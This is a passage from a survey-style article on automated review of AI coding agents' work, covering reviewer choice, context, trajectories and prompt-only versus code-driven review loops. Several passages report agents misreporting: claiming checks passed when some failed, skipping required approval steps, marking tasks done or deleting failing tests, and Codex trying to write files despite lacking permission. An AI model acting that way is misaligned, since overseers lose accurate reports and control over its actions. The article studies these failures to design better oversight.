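| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

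When given only the notes, none of the models could tell correct changes from defective ones. Each rejected both at about the same rate, and two rejected correct changes slightly more often. Llama rejected most changes, which is the only reason it seemed to catch far more defects than the much larger Qwen3.

Given the test results, five of the six models improved greatly on both measures, and the smallest did better than one nine times its size. But the same official tests determined which changes counted as correct, so the reviewer mainly had to read the result and act on it. Guo and colleagues present these figures as an upper limit, since a team reviewing new work has no official tests for it. In a separate set of changes, they also found cases where a small model rejected correct work because it misread a pass as a failure. They recommend that a program act on clear test results without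 asking a model.

They then built a system that did not need the official tests. It rejected empty submissions and changes that caused new errors in an automatic code check. For the rest, a model wrote a test from the request and the change, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the old code. Llama judged any submissions that these steps did not settle.

On 121 changes, this system rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the correct ones. A generated test that failed on the new code was good evidence of a defect, and rejections based on such failures were right 82% of the time. When the test passed and the system accepted the change, it was right only 30% of the time. About 26% of all the changes were correct, so a passing test was almost no evidence that a change was correct. Llama had to decide 85 of the 121 cases and made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

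A weaker model can review a stronger one if it has a reliable test to check the work against. Producing that test is the hard part, and switching to a larger reviewer wouldn't remove that difficulty.

### Do models favor their own code?

Another reason people give for using a different model as the reviewer is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. This is hard to measure because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right.

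Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of the same answers. For code, tests can provide the reference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) subtracts the number of programs that passed their tests from the number a model judged correct. A positive result means the model was too generous. If the result is zero, the model may still have made mistakes, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out.

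*Style, Not Self* (2026) compared how often a model chose its own code with how often other models chose it. The judges picked between two solutions to small Python problems without knowing which model had written each one. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's solution 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. The other judges therefore shared most of Claude's preference, but Claude chose its own solution about 11 to 12 percentage points more often than they did.

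This was the only clear case of self-preference in the study, and much of it seems to have come from a preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a written description, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. After the researchers normalized the code to reduce differences in style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own work. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, chose the other model's solution more often than its own in every pairing.

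A team worried about this kind of bias could normalize the code before review, which costs less than a second supplier. The usual remedy for the separate bias toward code that a model has just written in the same session is to review the code in a new session. Neither problem requires a different model, although a different model may still help if it favors other kinds of code.

### Who reviews AI code on GitHub

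The product often determines which model reviews which. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents in public projects between January 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number of AI-reviewed pull requests grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

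The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of these pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some receiving both kinds of review. GitHub Copilot reviewing its own pull requests accounts for 166,442, about two thirds of the total. Another product almost always reviewed Claude Code's pull requests.

Of the four products that reviewed both their own pull requests and those from other sources, three left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own. A product that was lenient toward its own work might be expected to leave fewer. However, a few pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the difference, and the two groups may have differed in size, language and project. More comments also don't necessarily mean a stricter review, because comments can be false alarms.

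The study can't show which pairing finds more bugs, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure whether the reviews were correct. They also couldn't tell which models each product used. A product may use several models or share one with another product.

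## What the reviewer can see

Any model that reviews a change can judge it only by what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The instructions, the request, the diff, every file the reviewer opens and the output of every command it runs all share this space. A large codebase doesn't fit. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on two company codebases that averaged more than 100,000 source files.

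Text that fits in the reviewer's context window can still make the review worse. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills, and that some start wrapping up early when they believe they are near the limit. A harness therefore has to choose what the reviewer receives.

### What the harness can show

| Material | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
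| Request and acceptance criteria | What the change should do | Whether the code does it |
| Diff | Which lines the worker changed | Unchanged code that the new lines depend on |
| Surrounding code | How existing functions behave and what relies on them | What the requester wanted |
| Test output | What happened on the tested inputs | Every other input |
| Worker's trajectory | Plans, assumptions, failed attempts and checks | Anything the worker never considered |

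*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worker's messages in a trajectory show what it intended and assumed, while the output of its commands shows what happened. A reviewer that compares the two can find assumptions the worker never tested.

Better instructions cannot make up for material the reviewer doesn't see. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared model judges that saw every step an agent took with judges that saw only its final reply. Some faults left the reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the reply could not tell those runs from faultless ones. A judge that saw and checked every step distinguished all of them from faultless runs.

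### A fault outside the diff

Suppose the worker has added the permission check to the CSV export, and the diff now contains these lines:

```
require_admin(user)
customers = get_customers()
return make_csv(customers)
```

Nothing here looks wrong, and the tests pass on a database of three customers. But `get_customers` is an older function in a file that the worker didn't change. Its first line is:

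```
def get_customers(page=1, per_page=100):
```

The function was written for the customer page, which shows 100 customers at a time, so the export stops after the first 100 without any error. A business with 2,000 customers gets a file that is missing 1,900 of them. A reviewer with only the diff would have to guess that the limit exists, while one that opens the unchanged file can see it immediately. A test with 101 customers would confirm the fault.

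Many bugs are not visible in the diff. Yang and colleagues judged that the diff showed only 46.1% of the bugs in the public projects they studied and 22.8% of those in the company codebases. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program. The odds that a reviewer found a bug were 2.6 times as high if the diff showed it.

Some review comments also refer to code outside the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on pull requests by agents and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item that the change had not touched. The odds of such a reference rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed many references.

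### Longer diffs

Yang and colleagues also provide the best evidence on length. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,800 pull requests, 1,000 of them public, each with a bug that people identified during review or after the merge. Each reviewer received the title, description and diff, and could search the repository and run code, but was not told that there was a bug. Three models voted on whether any of the reviewer's five most serious findings matched the known bug. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the public projects.

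After adjusting for the kind of change, the severity of the bug and other factors, the odds of finding the bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. Changes that mixed source code, tests and configuration were also harder to review. Repository size made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for diff size. These are associations, and longer changes may contain bugs that are harder to find in ways the study didn't measure.

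*Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports a larger drop, with its best reviewer's F1 score falling from 0.657 on diffs of fewer than 10 lines to 0.043 on diffs of more than 150. But the short diffs mostly came from planted bugs in small templates and the long ones from real projects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of realism. Also, only 14 diffs exceeded 150 lines.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) studied 330,000 pull requests in 182 GitHub projects and found that those with around ten files had the lowest risk of later bugs. Reviewers gave less attention to larger pull requests, but very small ones also carried a higher risk, perhaps because they gave reviewers too little context.

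### More surrounding code

If so many faults lie outside the diff, adding surrounding code to the prompt seems an obvious improvement. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found that it made reviews worse. The benchmark has 350 pull requests with the comments that human reviewers left on them, and Kumar tested eight models on 100 of these. Each model reviewed the same pull requests with three fixed prompts:

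- About 2,000 tokens: the diff, a summary of the main changes and basic details of the pull request.
- About 2,200 tokens: the same, plus surrounding code and notes on how settings affect behavior.
- About 2,500 tokens: the same, plus outlines of the tests.

With the shortest prompt, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues people had raised. All eight models scored lower with the longest prompt than with the shortest on a combined measure that rewards correct findings and penalizes invented ones. The sharpest drop was on issues that depended on unchanged code in the same file, where extra code should have helped most. On these issues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22 with the shortest prompt and 0.10 with the second prompt.

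Kumar concludes that the models could not keep their attention on the changed lines, and recommends showing them only the diff. The evidence doesn't support such a general rule. The prompts differed in length by only 500 tokens, so the experiment didn't test long contexts. The prompts were also meant to give only 40% of their space to the changed code, so the additions may have crowded out parts of the diff. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and couldn't search the repository or run anything.

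Well-chosen context can help. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) tested this on 1,438 reviews of programs written in Go and got its best results with context that combined neighboring code and similar past changes. Merging the findings of reviews with and without this context covered still more issues. For the CSV export, the most useful addition would be the few lines that define `get_customers`, since the rest of the customer module would mostly take up space.

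### The diff compared with the trajectory

Half of the critic designs in Zhang and colleagues' study gave the critic the full trajectory as well as the changes. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of tasks solved. The last two show wins minus losses against an ordinary run, as a percentage of comparisons.

| Tasks and critic design | Changes | Changes and trajectory |
|---|---|---|
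| Terminal-Bench, checks based on the requirements | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench, checks also based on the worker's claims | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, checks based on the requirements | 77.5 | 74.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, checks also based on the worker's claims | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Visual tasks, critic free to choose its checks | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| Visual tasks, critic required to look at the result | +23.8 | +21.6 |

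Critics given the trajectory did better on Terminal-Bench, those given the changes did better on visual tasks, and the results on SWE-bench Verified were mixed. Comparing each design with its own baseline widens the gap in the second row from 0.8 to 2.5 points. Critics given the trajectory cost 29% to 43% more on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving critics the task and the changes by default.

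They did not test why the results differ by type of task. Many Terminal-Bench tasks involve setting up a machine, and a diff may show little of that work. On the visual tasks, requiring the critic to look at the result closed most of the gap, so some critics may have relied on the trajectory instead of looking at the page.

Luo and colleagues compared more ways of using a trajectory. Agents in three configurations each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 changes. For each change, a model compared the agent's code with a reference solution hidden from the agents and reviewers, and listed the problems a reviewer should raise. This produced 882 expected comments. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the changes through two harnesses, always with access to the diff and the repository.

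| Additional material | Expected comments found |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% |
| Full trajectory, consulted after the reviewer has examined the code | 27.1% |
| Full trajectory, from which the reviewer first selects useful evidence | 27.8% |
| Only the user's request and the worker's messages | 29.0% |
| Full trajectory, turned into a list of questions linked to evidence | 30.4% |

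The full trajectory helped in only four of the six combinations of worker and harness. Reviewers had access to all of it but read only about 10% of its text. The worker's messages worked better alone than as part of the full trajectory, and they used fewer tokens than the list of questions.

Some of the gain may come from knowing what the user wanted, which is an important flaw in the comparison. Every trajectory-based method gave reviewers access to the user's request, while the reviewers with no additional material received no separate task description. The differences between the trajectory methods are more informative because all of them gave access to the request.

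### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

The argument for showing the worker's reasoning is that the reviewer can use it to decide what to test. One task in Luo and colleagues' study involved cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. Developers can register a "hook", their own function to replace the normal conversion. The worker had to add a way to keep valid fields when others failed to convert. It wrote in a message that its new code would still use existing hooks.

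The reviewer turned that statement into a test. It registered a hook that always produced 999, then ran the new code on the input "1". The result was 1, so the code had bypassed the hook. A reviewer who saw only the diff might not have thought of hooks, because the output looked like a normal conversion.

The argument against is that a confident explanation can persuade the reviewer to skip the test. Yang and colleagues found that every model approved a faulty condition in one CRBugBench task, taken from the browser automation project Selenium. The models accepted the intended behavior stated in a code comment and the pull request description, and missed that the code did something else. A comment above the export that reads "returns every customer" could have the same effect.

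In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) observed similar persuasion between two models, one that wrote a review and one that criticized it. In one case, the critic raised a real bug but gave in when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the final review omitted the bug. On SWE-PRBench, the pair had an F1 score of 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer. The pair's score rose to 0.533 when new instructions required both models to back their positions with specific code.

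Instructions can also set how the reviewer treats the worker's account. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the critics that examined the worker's claims had to treat each one as a hypothesis and try to disprove it by running the work. A harness can also withhold the trajectory until the reviewer has formed its own view of the code. Luo and colleagues tried this, and it produced a smaller gain than the other three ways of organizing the trajectory. That is some evidence against a strong persuasion effect, at least for reviewers instructed to check what they read.

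With the trajectory, reviewers gained some findings and lost others. In one of the six combinations, reviewers with the list of questions found 58 expected comments that reviewers with only the diff missed, but missed 28 that the diff-only reviewers found. Persuasion might explain some of those 28 misses, but two runs of the same reviewer would also differ.

### Making the material fit

To create a fresh context, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, which sees only what the harness passes on. This removes the clutter of earlier work, but it also removes every decision that the files don't record. If the owner said during the work that the export should ignore the customer page's filter, a fresh reviewer might report that correct behavior as a bug.

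Summaries keep more continuity. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and lets the same agent continue. The summary may leave out important details. For example, "the export reuses the existing customer query" is true but omits the limit of 100. Anthropic found that compaction was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still tended to finish early, so Anthropic's harness used fresh contexts. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, and the harness went back to compaction.

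A handoff file is a written record that one agent leaves for the next. It remains after an agent's context window is cleared and lets people inspect what the agents passed on, but it uses tokens and time. The next agent will miss anything the writer left out and may pick up the writer's mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues ran several review rounds, they gave each new critic the previous checklist and feedback. They instructed it to derive the requirements from the task again before using the old list, and to give the earlier verdict no authority.

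Splitting a change among several reviewers gives each one less to read, but a reviewer who sees only one part may miss how the parts interact. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) warns that cutting a change into single functions or blocks of lines leaves out definitions from elsewhere, which leads models to raise false alarms and miss important bugs.

Yang and colleagues tested a version in which a lead agent divided the investigation among sub-agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this lowered detection of bugs that people had caught before the merge by 3.7 percentage points and raised detection of bugs they had found later by 6.0 points. It cost about 3.5 to 3.8 times as much as a single reviewer. Asking one reviewer for a more comprehensive list of findings raised detection by 5.6 points for the first group of bugs and 5.0 for the second, at slightly lower cost than the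 standard instructions. They also recommend splitting unrelated work into separate pull requests before review, which avoids dividing a single piece of work.

The remaining option is to let the reviewer search the repository and open the files it needs. This works well for the CSV fault because the reviewer can look up `get_customers` without loading the whole codebase. But it must first identify the function as possibly relevant, and each file it opens takes up part of its context window.

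Reviewers usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. In CRBugBench, they opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the actual bug in 56.2%. They spent about three quarters of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. A reviewer that reads `per_page=100` still has to realize what it means for the export, which would be much easier if it ran the export with 101 customers.

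### When a review counts as having happened

All of this assumes that the material reaches the reviewer. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) shows that a harness can record a review as complete even when the material did not reach the reviewer. The paper studies OpenTerminalAgent, Xu's program for running coding agents from several companies. After one agent answers, an agent from another company reviews the answer. The review is advisory and cannot change the answer.

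Tests of the harness simulated faults by giving a stand-in for the reviewer only part of a 300,000-character input. The stand-in received 1% of the input, 50%, 99%, or everything but the last character, and each time it still returned a well-formed verdict that found no problems. An earlier version of the harness counted all four reviews as complete, whether the stand-in imitated Claude or Codex. The repaired version rejected all four.

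Two more defects also produced false completions:

- If someone canceled a review after the harness had read the verdict but before the reviewer's process had fully closed, the harness still counted the review.
- If the reviewer's process ended with an error code after producing a well-formed verdict, the harness counted that as well.

Xu and Chen found the error-code defect after they had started collecting data for another study. The harness had not recorded the error codes, so they could not tell which earlier reviews the defect had affected. They set aside 25 completed observations and two pending ones and started over. By 7 October 2026 they had eight new observations.

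Their rules for counting a review are as follows:

| Rule | What the harness must establish |
|---|---|
| Separate allowance | The reviewer uses a different provider's usage allowance from the worker's |
| Limited time | The review ends before its deadline and nobody cancels it, up to the moment the harness accepts the verdict |
| Restricted powers | The reviewer runs without permission to change the files |
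| Complete input | Every character reaches the reviewer |
| Usable result | The process ends without an error and returns a verdict that is neither empty nor malformed; every failure gets a named category |
| Lasting record | The harness saves the evidence for each attempt, including the error code, times, completeness of the input and model used |

A review counts only if it meets all the applicable rules. The harness must never treat a failed review as one that found no problems, because missing reviews would make the work look safer. The separate allowance matters mainly for assessing the cost of a second subscription, but the other rules would suit almost any automated reviewer.

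The permission rule was also useful. When Xu and Chen told real reviewers to write to temporary repositories, Claude had no tools for doing so, while Codex tried in all five trials. Every attempt failed, and no repository changed.

*Supervisors and Reviewers for AI Coding Agents* also reports a small pilot that tested whether the reviews were useful, using 20 completed turns, each consisting of a request and the agent's answer. In 8 of the 20, the reviewer made at least one material finding, which is a finding that would substantially improve the answer's correctness, safety or another important quality. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 19.1% to 63.9%, because there were so few turns. Claude's reviews of Codex produced material findings in 2 of 10 turns, and Codex's reviews of Claude in 6 of 10. The two groups had different tasks, so these results can't be used to determine which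 is the better reviewer.

An agent wrote the tasks, which all involved analyzing one codebase rather than changing it. A single Claude model judged which findings were material, and no human checked its judgments. The pilot therefore shows that a second agent can find substantial problems in a finished answer, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work or whether the software would improve.

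## Review cycles kept by instructions and review cycles kept by code

Xu and Chen's rules for counting a review work only because a program applies them. In many review cycles there is no such program, and the developer just adds a sentence to the worker's instructions, such as "when you finish, run the tests, have a second model review the changes, fix what it finds, and repeat until it finds nothing". This is a prompt-only loop, a review cycle that exists only as text. The worker acts as its own supervisor, deciding whether to call the reviewer, which findings to act on and when to stop.

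In a code-driven loop, an ordinary program calls the worker, the tests and the reviewer in a set order, and the worker can't skip or reorder them. Suppose the worker finishes the CSV export after a long run and reports success without requesting a review. A prompt-only loop ends there and the customer list stays open to everyone, but a code-driven loop still calls the reviewer.

Written instructions can still help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, five sentences in the system prompt raised scores by three to four points, and completion gates raised them by up to six. Procedures that look strict can also rely only on the prompt. In Abdo and Brom's gated workflow, for example, the agent was responsible for carrying out the checks.

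### Forms between the two

The Ralph loop puts very little in code. Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian open-source developer, described it in 2025 and named it after a simple-minded boy in *The Simpsons*. codecentric's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives a version with a task list:

```
while todo.md has open tasks:
    start a new agent: "Work on the next task from todo.md"
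    wait until the agent exits
```

In each run, the agent starts with an empty context and reads the specification and plan from files. It does one task, marks it as done and exits. codecentric used such a script to build a small web app for browsing and voting on quotes. The plan had 16 phases, with one run for each. The work took about four hours and cost around 70 euros. Nobody approves the agent's commands during a run, so the agent needs a sandbox.

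The script decides when to stop by reading a list that the worker edits, so if the worker marks the export as done without adding a permission check, the loop moves on to the next task. If the worker can never finish a task, this minimal version restarts it forever.

A stop hook is a command that the harness runs when the agent tries to finish. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, describes a Claude Code plugin that turns the Ralph loop into something similar: the user defines "done", and the plugin keeps the agent from exiting before then. A stop hook that runs tests can be this short:

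```
when the agent tries to stop:
    result = run the test suite
    if result is a pass:
        let the agent stop
    else:
        keep the agent running
        send it the error messages
```

The worker can no longer end the run by claiming that the tests pass. It could still delete a failing test, unless the harness protects the test files. A test that cannot pass on that machine would keep the worker running indefinitely, so the hook needs a limit on time or attempts.

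Some harnesses ask a model whether the worker has met its goal. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a Huawei harness in which an evaluator answers "continue", "complete" or "blocked" after each run of the inner loop. Limits on attempts, time and resources are separate, so the harness can distinguish a finished task from one that reached a limit. The evaluator can use the worker's own report, a separate assessment or both. If it uses only the report, the harness still relies on the worker to judge its own work. The Huawei team did not test the evaluator separately from the rest of the harness.

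A state machine divides the work into phases and specifies which phase may follow which. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *StateM*, store the phases in a file called a runbook. A coding runbook might have planning, implementation, self-review, repair and handoff. Within a phase, the worker is free to reason, edit and run commands. To leave it, the worker requests a move, and the program takes these steps:

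1. It confirms that the runbook allows the move.
2. It runs the checks for leaving the current phase.
3. It saves the progress so far.
4. It tests any conditions attached to that particular move.
5. It records the new phase.
6. It gives the worker the instructions for that phase.

If any of the first four steps fails, the worker stays in its current phase and sees what went wrong. A check can be a command, a person's decision, a model's review or a checklist that the worker fills in. Qin and colleagues warn that a completed checklist is still only the worker's own claim. StateM also has a stop hook, which lets the worker stop only if it has reached a final phase or is waiting for something outside its control.

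A second model can also act as manager, as in LoopArena. After each stretch of work, the manager either instructs the worker to advance or to verify something, or ends the run. The worker can end its current assignment but not the whole task. The program around them enforces the limits, including a cap of 600 worker turns or two hours of work.

In a fully code-driven loop, the program controls every step. One for the CSV export might look like this:

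```
feedback = none
repeat up to 3 times:
    run the worker with the request and feedback
    run the test suite
    if a test fails:
        feedback = the error messages
        start the next round
    run the reviewer with the request and the diff
    if the review did not complete:
        leave the loop
    if there are no open findings:
        open a pull request
        end as "success"
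    feedback = the findings
ask a person
end as "needs a person"
```

The program treats a crashed review as a reason to ask a person, and it never records a run that has used up its three rounds as a success. A person can interrupt any of these arrangements, but they differ in who can end a run without one:

| Form | What the code controls | Who can end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only loop | Nothing in the review cycle | The worker |
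| Ralph loop | Restarts with a fresh context | The worker, by marking the last task as done |
| Stop hook with tests | Whether the worker may stop | The worker, once the tests pass |
| Model that judges the goal | When the judge runs, and the limits | The judge, or a limit |
| State machine | The order of phases and the checks between them | The worker, once it reaches a final phase |
| Model as manager | The handovers and the limits | The manager, or a limit |
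| Code-driven loop with a round limit | The order of every step | The program, using the test results and the reviewer's findings |

### The case for code

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a program should have control:

1. A workflow contains two kinds of step. Looping, branching and keeping steps in order are correct only if they happen exactly as specified. Understanding a request, writing code and judging a result have no single correct output.
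2. Programming languages handle exact steps with certainty. A loop written to run eight times runs eight times, however long or complicated the task is.
3. A model samples its outputs from a probability distribution, including the outputs that decide what happens next. Each such decision therefore has some chance of being wrong.
4. Over a long run, these chances accumulate. A better model makes each error rarer but does not eliminate errors.
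5. Better instructions don't provide a guarantee either. A model with twenty or more rules to follow will attend to some and forget others.
6. If designers know the structure of a workflow in advance, they should therefore write it as a program and call the model only where the work needs judgment.

The effect in the fourth premise can be large. If a model makes the right decision 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the run, a run of 50 decisions succeeds 60.5% of the time. At 99.9% per decision, it succeeds 95.1% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for most coding work, though, because many mistakes can be corrected later. For example, a worker that forgets to run the tests after one edit can run them after the next.

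The second premise also establishes less than it seems to. A program can guarantee that a review takes place, but what it does next depends on what the reviewer finds. If the reviewer overlooks the missing permission check, the program will open the pull request with the code unchanged.

Qi and colleagues also argue that tracking the process in code saves space in the context window. A model that manages the whole process has to reread its history to work out where it is, so its context grows with every step. When a program tracks the process, each call needs only the material for its own step and short summaries of finished ones.

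One example is a program that starts one reviewer for each changed file, merges duplicate findings and sorts them by severity. If a reviewer stalls, the program can try again, use a stronger model or record the file as unreviewed. Like any review divided among several reviewers, it can miss problems in how the files interact.

Their main result comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer desktop tasks. Their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a code-driven loop, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks with at most 15 steps each. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps, and 80.4% for the best other system. The result only weakly supports code-driven review, because those systems also differ from theirs in ways other than whether code controls the loop, and the tasks don't involve programming.

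### How often agents skip written steps

The claim that models forget rules is easier to test. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 16 Java programming scenarios, based partly on interviews with programmers about their recent work. The scenarios include explicit instructions about the order of steps, the format of messages and when to wait for approval. A model played the user twice in each scenario, once relaxed and once irritable, which gave 32 conversations per agent. GPT-5.4 then reviewed each conversation.

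The paper prints the full report for one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its lapses in following instructions included the following:

- At least 15 of the 32 reviews reported skipped or merged steps, edits or tests before approval, or a failure to stop at a required checkpoint. In one case the agent jumped from step 2 to step 8.
- At least 14 reported replies in the wrong format, such as a missing step heading.
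- At least 10 reported failures in required verification. The agent claimed that every check had passed when some had failed, left out a required analysis, or ran a narrower check than the user had asked for.

Gemini was one of the weaker models, scoring 52 out of 100 for following instructions, while the best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 75. All the reviews came from a single judge model, and Podivilov and colleagues had compared such judges with people only in small informal trials. The counts therefore don't give a general rate for coding agents. But even the best model scored well below 100 for following instructions, so anyone building a harness that depends on a particular step can't assume that the worker will take it.

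Agents that follow the steps more closely don't necessarily produce better code. DeepSeek V4 Pro was significantly better than DeepSeek V4 Flash at following instructions, especially at waiting between steps and staying within the permitted files, but each passed the benchmark's objective checks in 28 of 32 conversations. Podivilov and colleagues suggest that Flash got more done in the time available by following the steps less closely, though it also ran more than twice as fast. Whether a departure from the instructions is acceptable depends on the step. Skipping a progress message does little harm, but editing the customer database before the owner approves the plan could do lasting damage.

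### The case for leaving control to the model

The main argument for model control is that a designer cannot foresee everything. Suppose the tests for the CSV export fail because the sandbox has the wrong version of the database. The program above would send the worker the error messages twice and, after a third failure, ask a person. A model in control could work out that the sandbox caused the failure, repair it and continue.

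Qi and colleagues accept that model control may suit exploratory work with no known structure. They also allow for combining model and program control, such as a program that has the model choose the next phase and then runs it.

Dividing a task into steps can also make a model's reasoning worse. Qin and colleagues cite Dennis and colleagues (2026), who found cases where a strong model did better with the whole procedure in its context than with a more heavily orchestrated version. When each step has a separate prompt, the model may lose track of how the steps connect, or the program may send it to the wrong step.

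Another argument is that parts of a harness become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic stopped clearing the context window once Claude no longer tended to finish early, and later removed the sprints from its harness. Designers who keep such parts after the model no longer needs them pay for extra calls and may limit what the model can do.

This argument applies to parts that make up for a weakness in the model. It applies less to a spending limit or a rule that a person must approve access to personal data, because these define what the owner permits, and a better model doesn't change that.

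### The COBOL experiment

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of the two kinds of control. COBOL is an old programming language that banks and governments still use. In the experiment, three models translated a standard collection of 382 COBOL test programs, averaging about 1,200 lines, into Python.

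With code control, a program put each translation through the same stages of applying the code, validating it and testing it. The model wrote the code, but the program determined which tools to use, in what order, when to retry and when to stop. With model control, the same model made those decisions. Both setups used the same prompts, available tools, settings and source programs.

Lwin and Kumar measured accuracy as the share of a program's tests on which the translation gave the same output as the original. They translated each program repeatedly and also calculated the average accuracy of the worst tenth of runs. A run counted as a success only if the translation ran without errors and passed every test.

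| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | Accuracy in the worst tenth | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |

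Code control had higher mean accuracy, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and did better in the worst runs. Model control had a higher success rate with all three models, by 1.6 to 3.4 points.

Both can be true because a translation that passes only some of its tests adds to accuracy but not to the success rate. Suppose each method translates ten programs with ten tests each. With code control, eight translations pass every test and two pass nine, for a success rate of 80% and an accuracy of 98%. With model control, nine pass every test and one passes five, for a success rate of 90% and an accuracy of 95%.

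The published averages fit this pattern. If every successful run was fully accurate, the unsuccessful runs gave wrong output on about 30% to 35% of tests when code controlled the review cycle and 44% to 57% when a model did. This may be because a model in control keeps repairing a nearly correct program until it passes, but sometimes makes a bad one worse. The experiment did not test this explanation.

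An organization that can use only fully working translations would prefer model control. One whose programmers will repair failed translations by hand might prefer code control, because the failures it produces are closer to correct.

The largest difference was in token use. On complex groups of programs, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while code control used about 400,000 to 700,000. Overall, code control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. With that saving, a team could run the code-controlled process two or three times on each program and keep the best result, which might close the gap in success rates, but the experiment didn't test this.

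The paper also gives costs of more than $140 and about $40 per successful translation for one group of programs. The higher figure is about $70 per million tokens, nearly three times the output price that Wang and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.8, a more powerful model. The token counts are therefore safer to rely on than the dollar figures.

The small differences in accuracy also warrant some caution, because Lwin and Kumar do not state how many times they ran each program or whether the differences are statistically significant. Their test totals look wrong too. The translations passed 9,006 tests with code control and 8,986 with model control, but the original COBOL programs passed only 8,886, and a faithful translation should fail the same tests as the original. The figures for the separate groups of programs also don't add up to the translations' totals.

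The task also suited code control unusually well, because every translation goes through the same stages and has a test suite that defines the right answer before work starts. The CSV export, by contrast, had no test for ordinary users until a reviewer thought of one. Lwin and Kumar expect model control to have advantages in exploratory work or where the specification is incomplete.

The experiment also did not test a good prompt-only loop. Because the prompts were identical, the model managing the loop had no special instructions for doing so. A written procedure might have made the loop cheaper or more consistent.

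### Models as managers

In LoopArena, the worker succeeded more often with a fixed program that restated the goal, and more often still with GPT-5.5, the best managing model. The results for individual tasks show that the two helped in different ways:

| Control | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 80 | 14 of 80 |
| Fixed program | 29 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
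| GPT-5.5 as manager | 36 of 80 | 22 of 80 |

The fixed program didn't increase the number of tasks the worker could solve at least once, but the worker solved them more consistently. GPT-5.5 increased both the number and the consistency.

GPT-5.5's whole lead over the fixed program came from SlopCodeBench, one of the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks, where an agent extends its own code through a series of checkpoints. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 16 of 63 runs there, and the fixed program succeeded in 3. On the other two benchmarks combined, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71 of 177 runs and the fixed program in 72. A managing model may therefore be worth its cost on long projects with several stages, although the evidence for this comes from only 21 tasks.

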